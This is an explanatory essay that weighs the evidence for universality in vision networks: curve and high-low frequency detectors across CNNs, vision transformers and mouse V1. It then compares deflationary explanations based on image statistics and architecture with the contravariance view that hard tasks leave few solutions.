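In their Circuits work, Olah and colleagues deliberately stated the claim boldly. Their model was Theodor Schwann, one of the founders of cell theory, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form freely in the way crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah's group thought a strong version of an idea was valuable even if it might turn out to be just as wrong.

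Most researchers already accepted that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer, and the argument extends this to later layers. If those layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be surprising for different networks to form the same ones. And if two networks have the same features in several successive layers, those features would likely connect in the same ways.

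The argument is weaker for later layers and for the connections between features. In 2020, many researchers doubted that later layers contained meaningful features at all, and some thought that classifiers relied mainly on texture or on patterns people can't perceive. The first layer is also a special case because it works directly on pixels. Later layers work on the output of earlier layers, so small differences between two networks could grow with depth. Networks that share a feature also need not share the connections that produce it, since there are at least two plausible ways to build a high-low frequency detector.

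Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds in the strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers fill in by observing many models. What researchers learned from InceptionV1 would then save them work on the next network. If universality is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. The article compares this to a biology in which every species has cells with completely different organelles, where it might no longer make sense to study cells in general. It is also possible that some lessons might carry over between networks and others wouldn't. Olah and colleagues thought research on circuits could survive even if universality is false, since the claims about features and circuits inside a single network would still stand.

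The comparison with chemistry also shows a difficulty in classifying visual features, which have no equivalent of atomic number. A chemist can measure an element's atomic number without first deciding where the element belongs. The Circuits researchers sorted the 1,056 early neurons of InceptionV1 into families by judgement, and described many of the families as categories of convenience. If Fel and colleagues are right that all the curve neurons read from one continuous family, a table of features should list curves once, not ten times. Their evidence for this family comes only from InceptionV1. In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, they found families for other things, such as lighting and shadows.

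### The evidence, network by network

In the Circuits thread, Olah and colleagues showed examples of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from InceptionV1 and three other classifiers: AlexNet, VGG19 (a plain stack of convolutions) and ResNetV2-50 (a residual network, whose blocks of layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it). Ten months later, another article in the thread, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, added the depths at which the detectors appear and examined more networks, including two of InceptionV1's successors. Most of these networks were trained on ImageNet, and the rest on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by the kind of place they show.

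| Network | Training images | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | ImageNet | Ten in mixed3b, others in nearby layers | Fifteen in mixed3a, about 33% of the way through |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | Example shown | Examples shown, about 29% of the way through |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | Example shown | Example shown |
| ResNetV2-50 | ImageNet | Example shown | Examples shown, about 29% of the way through |
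| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | Network listed, no example shown | Found, depth not given |
| InceptionV4 | ImageNet | Not mentioned | Examples shown, about 33% of the way through |
| Networks trained on Places365 | Places365 | Reported, networks not named | Three "candidate" detectors in AlexNet |
| Plain convolutional networks trained from scratch | ImageNet | "Repeatedly" observed, no examples | "Repeatedly" observed, no examples |

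"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" reports Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors in the first layer of every vision model examined. This is the easiest recurrence to check, because anyone can display first-layer weights as small pictures.

InceptionV1 is one of the poorer examples of a network with Gabor filters in its first layer. Its filters are messy, and a later retrained version of the network, from Google's TF-Slim software library, has cleaner ones. Both versions have the same kind of filter, but its quality seems to depend on the training. Someone who required the weights to match closely might have concluded that InceptionV1 lacked proper Gabor filters, even though its next layer builds good edge detectors from them. Gabor filters are the weakest evidence for the view that features recur because they are needed for vision, since the statistics of photographs may be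 enough to produce these filters.

The networks in the table are less varied than they look. All of them are convolutional, and most learned to sort the same photographs into the same categories. Universality is supposed to hold across tasks as well as models, so the Places365 row matters most, but it has some of the least evidence. The texture changes in AlexNet's three candidates run down-up, left-right and up-down, so one of the four main directions has no example. The authors call these candidates only "approximate". They also concede that one could imagine an artificial set of images on which high-low frequency detectors would not arise, though they expect to find them with most practical datasets.

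*High-Low Frequency Detectors* defines a feature's depth as the index of its layer divided by the total number of layers, and the figures it gives for four networks all fall between 29% and 33%. A feature that forms at a similar relative depth in networks of very different length might well be a normal step from pixels to objects. However, the measure is coarse. AlexNet's 29% corresponds to the second of seven layers, so the neighbouring layers would have given 14% and 43%. In InceptionV1, with each module counted as one layer, mixed3a is the fourth of twelve, and moving one layer in either direction changes the figure by eight percentage points. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence that the feature forms in the first half of these networks than that it forms at a particular stage.

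### Matches made by eye

Most entries in the table rest on only a few pictures. For the high-low frequency detectors, researchers placed synthetic images for neurons in the other networks next to those for the most similar neurons in InceptionV1. The comparison was strict in one respect, because it used individual neurons rather than weighted combinations of neurons, which would have made a likeness easier to find.

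The comparison across networks was loose in some respects. The articles don't give the number of detectors found in each of the other networks, or the number of neurons someone had to look through to find them. They report no failures and no rule set in advance for what would have counted as one. Olah and colleagues wrote that curve detectors exist in every "non-trivial" vision model they had carefully examined, but they didn't list all those models or define "non-trivial".

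An invented calculation shows why a fixed rule matters. Take a layer of 256 neurons, the size of mixed3a, that contains no real high-low frequency detectors. Suppose a judge mistakes an unrelated neuron for one in 1% of cases. The chance of at least one false match in the layer is

$$1-0.99^{256}\approx 0.92,$$

so a single good-looking example from a new network is worth little. A whole family is much harder to find by accident. If false matches fall evenly and independently into eight orientations, the chance of at least one in each orientation is

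$$\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{0.01}{8}\right)^{256}\right)^{8}\approx 0.00003.$$

With a more generous judge, who is wrong in 10% of cases, the same formula gives 0.72.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* states that each network has its own family of detectors that together cover the full 360 degrees. This statement is more important than the pictures. Chance is a poor explanation for such complete families, provided that the researchers were strict about what counted as a detector. They probably were, since they had spent months on these features, but a reader can't check this from the examples.

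Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal" and said they had not yet compared networks enough to give confident answers. They suspected that universality was true but couldn't say whether the recurrence of some low-level features was "the exception or the rule". By January 2021 they were more confident, writing that high-low frequency detectors "seem to be the rule". They had added InceptionV4 to the list of networks but still gave no counts. They had also analyzed the weights in three other networks, though that analysis concerns the wiring more than the features.

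The Circuits team first planned a single paper on curve detectors, then split it into three: one on how the neurons behave, one on their circuits, and one comparing models. The first two appeared in 2020 and 2021, but the third never appeared and is not among the nine articles in the thread's index. The published comparison of curve detectors across convolutional networks therefore consists of the examples in *Zoom In* and a few remarks elsewhere.

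The remark about combing may be better evidence than the examples. Combing is the Circuits researchers' name for a quirk of curve detectors: short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, slightly excite the neuron. The researchers saw this in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on Places365. Anyone looking for curve detectors will pick out neurons that respond to curves, so that resemblance is partly a product of the search. But a neuron doesn't have to show combing to be called a curve detector, so the recurrence of combing is harder to attribute to selection.

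Combing complicates the idea that features recur because vision needs them. The Circuits thread lists several possible explanations for it without favouring any. Combing may reflect common objects, since wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim. It may help with detecting fur, or sharpen the contrast between a curve and its surroundings. It may also be a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors, with no use of its own. In that case, part of what recurs would come from how networks are built, and usefulness would not fully explain why a feature recurs.

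### Curve features in vision transformers

Since 2020, researchers have been able to test this view on vision transformers, which have a quite different design. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token take in information from any of the others. InceptionV1 instead slides small filters across the picture, layer after layer.

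*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers three such networks. One learned from labels, as InceptionV1 did. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels. Neurons in vision transformers are more likely than those in convolutional networks to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer. Theirs were of the "top-k" kind, which keeps the $k$ most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero:

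$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the token's list of numbers at that layer, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $z$ lists the activations of the features.

The researchers then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. They also rated a random mixture of 640 features and neurons from each layer without knowing which were which, and sixteen people from outside the field took part in this comparison. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer.

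Some early-layer features responded to curves. To test them, the researchers repeated an experiment from the Circuits thread, showing curves at different angles and plotting each feature's response around a circle. In the second layer of the transformer trained on labels, each curve detector responded at its own angle, and together they covered all angles. The paper also traces a circuit for one curve feature.

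This is the best evidence so far that curve detection doesn't depend on convolution. It is also more systematic than the 2020 evidence, because the researchers labelled a fixed number of features in every layer before they examined the curve detectors. But the network still learned from labelled photographs, so the same experiment on CLIP and DINOv2 would better test whether curve detectors recur across tasks.

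If the transformer layer represents curve orientation continuously, as Fel and colleagues argue InceptionV1 does, a good autoencoder will leave no gaps between its curve features. Full coverage would then show that the layer carries information about curves at every angle, but not that the transformer has distinct detectors like the ten curve neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b, which do leave gaps.

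The other qualification is that features in the transformer's earliest layers depend on how a shape falls on the grid of patches, whereas a neuron in InceptionV1 computes the same function everywhere in the picture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a detector for L-shaped corners that responds when the corner fits within the grid but not when it is split between patches. "Corner detector" is a fair description of this feature and of some neurons in InceptionV1, but if the picture moved a few pixels and the corner was split, only the InceptionV1 neurons would still respond. The paper's examples of features the two designs share are edges, curves and low-frequency textures, and do not include changes from fine to coarse texture.

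### Curve cells in monkeys

Brains differ from classifiers much more than transformers do. They learn without ImageNet labels, and their cells don't share weights across the visual field. If curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors also exist in animals, the design of artificial networks can't fully explain why these features recur.

Before curve detectors were found in image classifiers, neuroscientists had described cells in macaque V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, that respond selectively to curves. The Circuits work modelled its experiments with drawn curves on this earlier research. It also cites an experiment in which another team used something like feature visualization on a V4 neuron. One of the images that excited the cell most was a round shape with lines protruding from it, which looks like combing. This is weak evidence, as the Circuits work acknowledges,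 because it rests on one resemblance in one cell.

People knew about curve cells before they looked for them in networks, so curves can't show that networks predict anything about brains. Olah and colleagues were more excited by the possibility that artificial networks could predict a feature that was then discovered in biology, which they wrote would be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis". Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

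### Two-part cells in the mouse

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since found something similar to high-low frequency detectors in mouse V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, they set out to learn which changes to a picture a neuron ignores, and were not looking for these detectors.

On the first day of each experiment, researchers showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs from ImageNet and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons with a laser microscope. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any picture. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the predictions for new photographs had a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses.

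The researchers then used this model to find the image $x^*$ that should excite a given neuron most. Starting from $x^*$, they generated twenty further images $x_1,\dots,x_{20}$ that differed from each other as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while still satisfying

$$f(x_i) \ge 0.85\,f(x^*),$$

where $f$ is the response that the model predicts. Whatever varies among the twenty images is something the neuron tolerates. On the second day, the same mouse saw the images while the researchers recorded from the same neurons. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than the model had predicted. Control images that were closer to the best image in their pixels, but varied in random directions, produced only 55% of the response to the varied images.

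For many neurons, one part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other accepted any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested it by composing new images with this structure, which drove the living neurons at 86% of the level of the original twenty images. Images with a movable texture over the whole field reached only 31%.

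The two parts also differed in how fine their detail was. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, the textured part had the higher spatial frequency in about 77% of cases and the lower in about 5%. To see whether this had anything to do with objects, the researchers took photographs of birds with known outlines and replaced both bird and background with stripes. They then asked the model which pieces of these pictures each neuron would respond to most. For 99.1% of the neurons, the best piece contained a boundary:

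| Difference across the boundary in the best piece | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Spacing of the stripes only | 39.2% |
| Orientation of the stripes only | 21.6% |
| Both | 38.3% |

By contrast, most simulated versions of the two classic cell types in V1 preferred a single set of stripes with no boundary. This was true of 83.3% of simulated simple cells, which resemble Gabor filters, and 75% of simulated complex cells, which tolerate shifts in the position of the stripes. The procedure therefore does not automatically produce a preference for boundaries.

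The mouse cells probably don't resemble parts of a convolutional network merely because the images came from one, since living neurons also responded to the two-part images in the second day's recordings. The researchers also obtained similar images with a different model architecture. The experiment with birds and stripes is weaker evidence because it took place entirely inside the model.

### How close the mouse cells are to high-low frequency detectors

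Ding and colleagues write in their discussion that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be a common feature of biological and artificial vision. The abstract of an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), made a stronger claim, that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract doesn't mention artificial networks in this connection.

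The more cautious version of this view is easier to defend. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 draw on two general groups of neurons, one for fine texture and one for coarse, and within each group the particular pattern matters little. The mouse cells seem more selective. When researchers replaced a neuron's preferred texture with one that suited another neuron, the response fell to 74%. When they replaced the fixed part with random pieces of photographs, it fell to 55%. The second result is hard to interpret because a random piece of a photograph may contain fine detail where the cell responds best to smoothness, and that would weaken a high-low frequency detector's response too. A better comparison would test the fifteen detectors in mixed3a with the same procedure as the mouse neurons and measure how much their varied images differ.

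It is debatable whether this counts as the successful prediction that Olah and colleagues hoped for. The suggestion was on record in 2020, and the mouse experiment was not designed to confirm it, which makes the agreement more impressive. But nobody had specified what a high-low frequency detector would look like in a brain, which animal or brain area should have one, or how common they should be. The two lines of work also had some contact, as Sophia Sanborn, whom Olah and colleagues thank for discussing the links to neuroscience, co-wrote the mouse study.

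Ding and colleagues also studied connections between cells, using MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings of neurons in one mouse with a map of the synapses between them. Among 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the sending one. The average increase was 0.16 on an index where a typical simple cell scores 0 and a complex cell 1, compared with 0.14 for pairs whose fibres ran close together without connecting. This fits the general picture that tolerance builds up in stages, but it doesn't show whether a two-part cell gets its input from separate cells for fine and coarse texture, as the detectors in InceptionV1 do.

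Mice may also be a poor guide to other animals. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) cites evidence that complex spatial features emerge earlier in the visual pathway of mice than in that of primates, so Gabor filters describe mouse V1 less well. A texture-change cell in mouse V1 might therefore correspond to something at a later stage in a monkey, or to nothing. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that no neuron in three visual areas of the mouse responded to a figure against its background consistently across all the textures tested. People do seem to use the same cue as the mouse cells. According to research that Ding and colleagues cite, they often see the region with finer detail as the object. This is evidence about perception, not single cells, and Ding and colleagues suggest looking for the same structure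 in monkeys and other nonhuman primates.

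## The view that images and architecture produce these features

Researchers have found these features only in systems that process images of the same physical world, and most of the networks are also convolutional. On the deflationary view, the features recur only because of these similarities. Photographs are full of edges, curves and blurred backgrounds, and a convolutional network has to process them with small filters. If almost any system that learns from photographs in this way ends up with Gabor filters, then finding them in a second classifier is evidence about photographs and convolution, but hardly evidence about how either network recognizes a husky.

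If images and architecture are enough to produce these features, the features should also appear in systems that don't recognize anything. Gabor filters do appear in such systems, and researchers knew this more than twenty years before the Circuits thread. Olah and colleagues instead suggested that networks develop curve detectors because curves are useful for recognizing objects.

### Edge filters without a task

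In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether the statistics of natural scenes could account for the edge-like response patterns of simple cells in the visual cortex. They treated a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$, which stay the same for every image, with coefficients $a_i$ that change from one image to the next. Their program searched for the patterns that minimize

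$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The formula has two terms, and neither involves objects, labels or edges. The first is the squared error between the patch $I$ and its reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, with $S(x)$ chosen as $\log(1+x^2)$, $|x|$ or a similar function. The constant $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy.

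The second term favours sparse codes because the same total energy (the sum of the squared coefficients) incurs a smaller penalty when fewer coefficients carry it. With $S(x)=\log(1+x^2)$ and $\sigma=1$, two coefficients of 1 have a total energy of 2 and a penalty of $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. A single coefficient of $\sqrt2$ has the same energy but a penalty of only $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The program therefore tends to describe each patch with a few strong coefficients. Sparse autoencoders applied to a layer of a network make much the same trade-off.

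Olshausen and Field used 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of scenery in the American Northwest, which they first filtered so that coarse detail would not dominate. For each patch, the program held the patterns fixed and adjusted the coefficients until $E$ stopped falling. After every 100 patches, it changed the patterns slightly in the direction that reduced $E$. The 192 patterns started as random values, and after about 400,000 patches the vast majority had become small, oriented regions of light and dark, each at its own scale.

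The edge-like Gabor filters came from the photographs, since the program learned other features when Olshausen and Field gave it artificial images. It learned single pixels from images made of a few isolated bright pixels, and gratings from images made of a few gratings.

These features did not come from the photographs' simplest statistics, the correlations between pairs of pixels. Principal component analysis uses only these correlations to find the perpendicular patterns that capture the most variance. Its patterns spread over the whole patch and mostly look nothing like the responses of simple cells. Noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as the photographs produces the same patterns. Unlike such noise, a photograph has strong contrast at a few edges and large areas that are nearly blank. *Sparsely distributed contours dominate extra-striate responses to complex scenes*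 illustrates this by comparing a natural scene with a scrambled version that has an identical power spectrum. A simple filter's responses to the original have a much more peaked distribution, with most of them near zero.

Bell and Sejnowski (1996) found similar filters with a different method. To address the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's question, "Why do we have edge detectors?", they looked for filters whose outputs on natural scenes are as statistically independent as possible. This method, independent component analysis, requires more than uncorrelated outputs. Suppose two independent signals have equal variance and each is zero most of the time. Their sum and difference are also uncorrelated, so correlations can't identify the original pair. But whenever only one signal is active, the sum and difference are both non-zero, so they aren't independent. Independence therefore identifies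 the original pair, as long as the signals aren't Gaussian.

Some of Bell and Sejnowski's filters were Gabor-like, and their outputs were sparser than those of filters from principal component analysis. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* reports fairly similar filters from another kind of model trained without labels.

The learned filters resemble biological ones in kind more than in exact shape. Olshausen and Field's patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* also cites work by Ringach, who found important differences between independent components and macaque simple cells.

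InceptionV1 may have Gabor filters for a different reason, since its training reduced classification errors and never rewarded sparseness or independence. But if several different objectives lead to the same kind of filter on the same kind of picture, we can't learn much about classification from finding that filter in a classifier.

### Stripes from symmetry

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) also derives striped filters without using the statistics of photographs. It starts from the fact that the output should stay the same under some changes to the input, such as moving a husky a few pixels to the left in an image.

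The simplest case is a ring of $d$ pixels with values $x_0,\dots,x_{d-1}$ and a unit that computes

$$\Big|\sum_{g=0}^{d-1} w_g\,x_g\Big|^2,$$

where the weights $w_g$ may be complex numbers. Suppose that the output must stay the same, for every possible picture, when the picture moves one pixel around the ring. Moving the picture has the same effect as moving the weights in the opposite direction, so the moved weights must always give the same output as the original ones. This is possible only if each weight equals its neighbour multiplied by one fixed number $c$ of size 1. After $d$ steps, the ring closes and the first weight must return to its original value, so $c^d=1$. Therefore

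$$w_g = w_0\,e^{2\pi i k g/d}$$

for some whole number $k$. These weights form a wave that fits exactly $k$ times around the ring. Its real part is a cosine and its imaginary part a sine, so the requirement of invariance forces the unit to have stripes.

Marchetti and colleagues prove a version for any finite group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. The result covers several kinds of network and, under additional conditions, the first layer of a deep network. In their experiments, they trained networks on random noise, requiring only that an input and its transformed copy give the same output and that the weights stay close to orthogonal. For groups of six and eight transformations, they could then work out from the learned weights how the transformations combine.

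The theory does not fully explain real Gabor filters. In the theory, the wave has the same strength all around the ring, while a Gabor filter fades towards its edges. Marchetti and colleagues write that they would need to extend the theory to cover such localized filters and ordinary real-valued weights. For now, the symmetry argument explains the stripes, and sparse coding explains why they occupy a small patch.

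The symmetry argument also depends partly on the task. It requires the output to stay the same when the picture moves, and in a classifier this requirement comes from the labels. Almost any object-naming task would impose the same requirement, though, so it still reveals little about how a particular network tells one object from another.

### The same spatial patterns, even with random labels

Both derivations concern filters that work directly on the input. Weights in later layers are harder to compare between networks because each network's weights apply to different incoming channels. Guth and Ménard (2024) avoided this problem in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* by separating the spatial layout of the weights from the channels they connect.

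They trained VGG-11, a plain network with eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet. In each layer, every pair of an incoming channel $c$ and an outgoing channel $o$ has its own $k \times k$ grid of weights. If we write each grid as a list $w_{oc}$ of $k^2$ numbers, the spatial covariance of the layer is the average

$$C = \frac{1}{C_{\text{out}}C_{\text{in}}}\sum_{o,c} w_{oc}\,w_{oc}^{\top},$$

where $C_{\text{out}}$ and $C_{\text{in}}$ are the numbers of channels. This table records which positions in the grid tend to have similar weights. Its eigenvectors are themselves $k\times k$ patterns, and one can build any grid in the layer by adding them up in some proportion. The eigenvalues measure how much each pattern contributes overall, and a few patterns dominated.

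From the second layer onwards, Guth and Ménard found nearly the same leading patterns in every layer, though the patterns spread out slightly with depth. Filters of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 gave visibly corresponding sets, as did networks trained on ImageNet and on two collections of tiny photographs, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. The set also appeared, slightly distorted, in a network trained on ImageNet with random labels. Such a network can only memorize its labels, because the pictures labelled "husky", for example, have nothing in common. The first layer, where Gabor filters usually form, had different patterns.

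Guth and Ménard then built a network that passes each channel through ten fixed spatial filters (the first five patterns and their negatives), and trained only the 1×1 weights that mix the results. They report that this network recovers most of the usual performance but give no accuracy figures.

This is good evidence that object categories don't determine the spatial patterns. Since every dataset consisted of photographs, the experiment can't separate the influence of the pictures from that of the architecture and the training method. It may also take very little to produce such a shared set. As an invented example, take a row of three weights, each with variance 1, where neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and the two ends have a correlation of 0.25. The eigenvectors are then approximately

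$$(1,\;1.19,\;1),\qquad (1,\;0,\;-1),\qquad (1,\;-1.69,\;1).$$

The patterns amount to a blur, a difference between the two sides, and a contrast between the centre and the sides. Other layers will have similar patterns, whatever they detect, if their neighbouring weights tend to be alike and have no overall preference for left or right.

These patterns are also compatible with very different circuits. The Circuits articles favour a construction for high-low frequency detectors in which the weights from a fine-texture neuron run roughly 1, 0, −1 across the filter, which is the second pattern. The rival construction needs a stripe down the middle, 0, 1, 0, which is 0.35 times the first pattern minus 0.35 times the third. A network could use either construction and have the same spatial eigenvectors. The constructions differ in which incoming channels receive which layout.

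Guth and Ménard's results on the channels are less favourable to the deflationary view. They rotated the layers of different networks into a common frame and compared the weights across channels. Networks trained on different photographs, including two sets of ImageNet classes with no overlap, had similar channel weights in the earlier layers and less similar ones in the deeper layers. A network trained with true labels and one trained with random labels were much less similar, scoring about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is what a random rotation would give and 1 is what two samples from the same distribution would give. But two networks trained with different random labels resembled each other closely up to the fifth layer.

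The labels therefore influence how a network combines its earlier features, even though they hardly affect the spatial patterns. One can't attribute all of this influence to knowledge of objects, because memorizing random labels is an odd task and may need an unusual representation. Still, a circuit such as the one for curves depends as much on which channels it combines as on the spatial patterns, so the random-label result doesn't show that images and convolution are enough to produce it.

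### Untrained networks and raw pixels

If the pictures or the architecture alone produced the agreement between networks, it should appear without any training. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, as part of a comparison of 162 vision models, including GoogLeNet.

They showed each model 22,248 photographs of objects and recorded its penultimate layer, the last one before the output. From these recordings they computed how similar each pair of photographs is to the model, then approximated all the similarities with 50 dimensions. A dimension is a list $w$ with one non-negative number per photograph, such as high numbers for pictures of food and low ones for the rest. For each pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one and measured the agreement of each matched pair as

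$$\frac{(w\cdot w')^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert w'\rVert^2}.$$

After a correction for chance, a dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in all the other models. The same procedure works for things that aren't trained models, which gives the following averages:

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Each other | 0.196 |
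| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Pixels (first 50 principal components) | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Each other | 0.223 |

The pixels did no better than noise, and the untrained networks did only slightly better. So the dimensions that trained models share don't come directly from the images or from the architecture before training. This counts against the simplest version of the deflationary view.

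The last row of the table supports a different part of this view. Untrained networks, with 79 different architectures and random weights, agreed with one another about as well as trained models do, but the dimensions they shared were mostly different from those that trained models share. Agreement between networks therefore doesn't require learning, and measuring agreement alone cannot distinguish a learned feature from a by-product of passing photographs through layers of random filters. One way to tell them apart is to compare the networks with something outside them, such as brain activity. Among trained models, higher universality was correlated with better prediction of activity in a high-level visual area of the macaque brain, at 0.74. The correlation was only 0.06 among untrained networks.

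Mahner and colleagues could also test the effect of the task. Their set included 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained for a different task, such as estimating depth, removing noise or classifying objects. Universality varied with the type of task and was highest for the networks that classified objects or scenes, which suggests that images and architecture don't fully determine what a network learns.

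These results come from the penultimate layer, far beyond the curve detectors. Mahner and colleagues also compared trained models at three earlier depths and found more agreement: 0.377 a tenth of the way through, 0.349 at the midpoint and 0.243 at nine tenths. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since each depth has its own reference set. In InceptionV1, high-low frequency detectors sit around a third of the way through and curve detectors around two fifths, so both fall between the first two depths. But Mahner and colleagues ran the controls with noise, pixels and untrained networks only on the penultimate layer. Untrained networks might resemble trained ones much more in early layers, which are closer to the pixels. The comparison with curve detectors is also inexact because a dimension in this study sorts whole photographs, while a curve detector responds to a small part of one.

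### What a shared cause does and doesn't undermine

Even if photographs cause every network to develop curve detectors, the detectors are still real. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because both move through water, and the shape still helps each of them swim. The evidence that neuron 379 detects curves comes from InceptionV1 itself, so it does not depend on why other networks have curve detectors. The origin of a feature also does not determine how a network uses it. A network could acquire edge filters because of the statistics of its training images and then rely on them to recognize huskies.

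The deflationary view weakens the argument that curve detectors must be useful because they recur. Several classifiers trained on ImageNet don't provide independent evidence that recognizing objects requires curve detectors. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) value universal behaviours because they clarify which phenomena call for explanation. By that reasoning, the recurrence of curve detectors could be a good target for theory even if it confirms nothing about object recognition.

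Convolution may make curve features more likely, but it can't be necessary for them, because vision transformers and the brains of monkeys have them too.

A defender of the view could reply that the evidence from transformers depends on sparse autoencoders, which have an objective very like Olshausen and Field's. Because an early layer still carries much of the original picture, an autoencoder might extract curves from the statistics of the pictures, whether or not the transformer uses them. Training the same kind of autoencoder on a transformer with random weights would help settle this. If it also found curve features at every angle, those found in the trained network would be much weaker evidence of learning.

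### From Gabor filters to curves

The view that images and architecture produce these features is most convincing for edge detectors, which were the least disputed. Sparse coding and independent component analysis, applied to pixels, produce one layer of edge-like filters. Olshausen and Field noted that pairwise statistics cannot describe curved edges in particular. They left open whether the remaining statistical structure of natural images could explain how cells at later stages respond.

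Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005) went one stage further in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*. They passed natural images through modelled complex cells and applied independent component analysis to the outputs. The resulting features respond to contours and combine fine and coarse detail at the same place. Hoyer and Hyvärinen had already obtained contour units from a multilayer sparse coding network in a 2002 paper. In *Publications*, Hyvärinen lists that paper as work on the same subject and describes the 2005 result as an example of predicting new kinds of cells from image statistics.

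These contour features are a step towards curve detectors and were learned without labels, but they resemble the line detectors in InceptionV1's conv2d2 more than the curve detectors in mixed3b. The researchers designed the complex cells by hand, so only the last stage came from the statistics of images.

High-low frequency detectors are even harder to explain this way. The features that Hyvärinen and colleagues derived add up activity at different frequencies in one place, because a sharp edge contains both fine and coarse detail. A high-low frequency detector does nearly the reverse, responding to a difference in frequency between two places. Photographs plausibly favour such a feature because lenses have limited focus, but that is not a derivation. The random-label experiment suggests a practical test, which is to train InceptionV1 on ImageNet with shuffled labels. If it developed both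 high-low frequency detectors and curve detectors, the images and the architecture would be enough to explain them. If it developed only Gabor filters, the labels would have to be part of the explanation.

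## The view that hard tasks leave few solutions

Sorting photographs into a thousand categories is much harder than finding edges, and there may be few ways for a network to do it well. If so, curve detectors recur because almost any accurate network of a given type has to compute much the same intermediate features. Their recurrence would then be evidence about how these networks work, since separately trained networks would have to resemble each other inside.

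Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions the contravariance principle. They picture each setting of a network's weights as a point in a landscape, where height stands for performance on the task. If the landscape has a single peak and all good settings lie near it, any network that performs well must have the features found there. If it has many peaks far apart, a particular network's features are mostly an accident of its history. The architecture also affects the shape of the landscape, so the argument applies to networks of the same type.

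Cao and Yamins think vision is close to the single-peak case. Networks trained only to recognize objects, without any brain recordings, predict the responses of neurons at several stages of the primate visual system. They predict the responses of V1 cells substantially better than the Gabor formula or Olshausen and Field's sparse code does. Cao and Yamins infer that the requirements of later stages shape the first one, so the statistics of photographs would not fully explain edge filters. But an object-recognition network also has many more layers and features than a sparse code, so its task may not be the only reason it predicts V1 better.

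Adding demands can never enlarge the set of solutions, because a network that meets ten demands also meets any five of them. But even a small set of solutions can contain networks with nothing in common. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi give theorems that state when two solutions must agree neuron by neuron.

### The matching theorem

Suppose networks A and B match linearly at two successive layers, before ReLU. The matching theorem states that every "used" neuron in the first of these layers must then have a partner in the other network, as in a neuron match. A neuron is used if it meets three conditions:

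- The inputs lie on both sides of its threshold, including inputs very close to it.
- The next layer gives its output some weight.
- No other neuron in the layer switches on or off at the same boundary.

A neuron whose input never crosses the ReLU threshold either always outputs zero or always passes its input on unchanged, so its ReLU adds no nonlinearity to the network.

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the number of used neurons it requires. For layer $\ell$ and a permitted error (or loss) $\varepsilon$, this number is

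$$m_\ell(\varepsilon)=\min\{k : \text{some network with at most } k \text{ used neurons in layer } \ell \text{ has loss} \le \varepsilon\},$$

where all the networks have the same general architecture. Lowering $\varepsilon$ rules out some networks and admits no new ones, so $m$ can only rise or stay the same.

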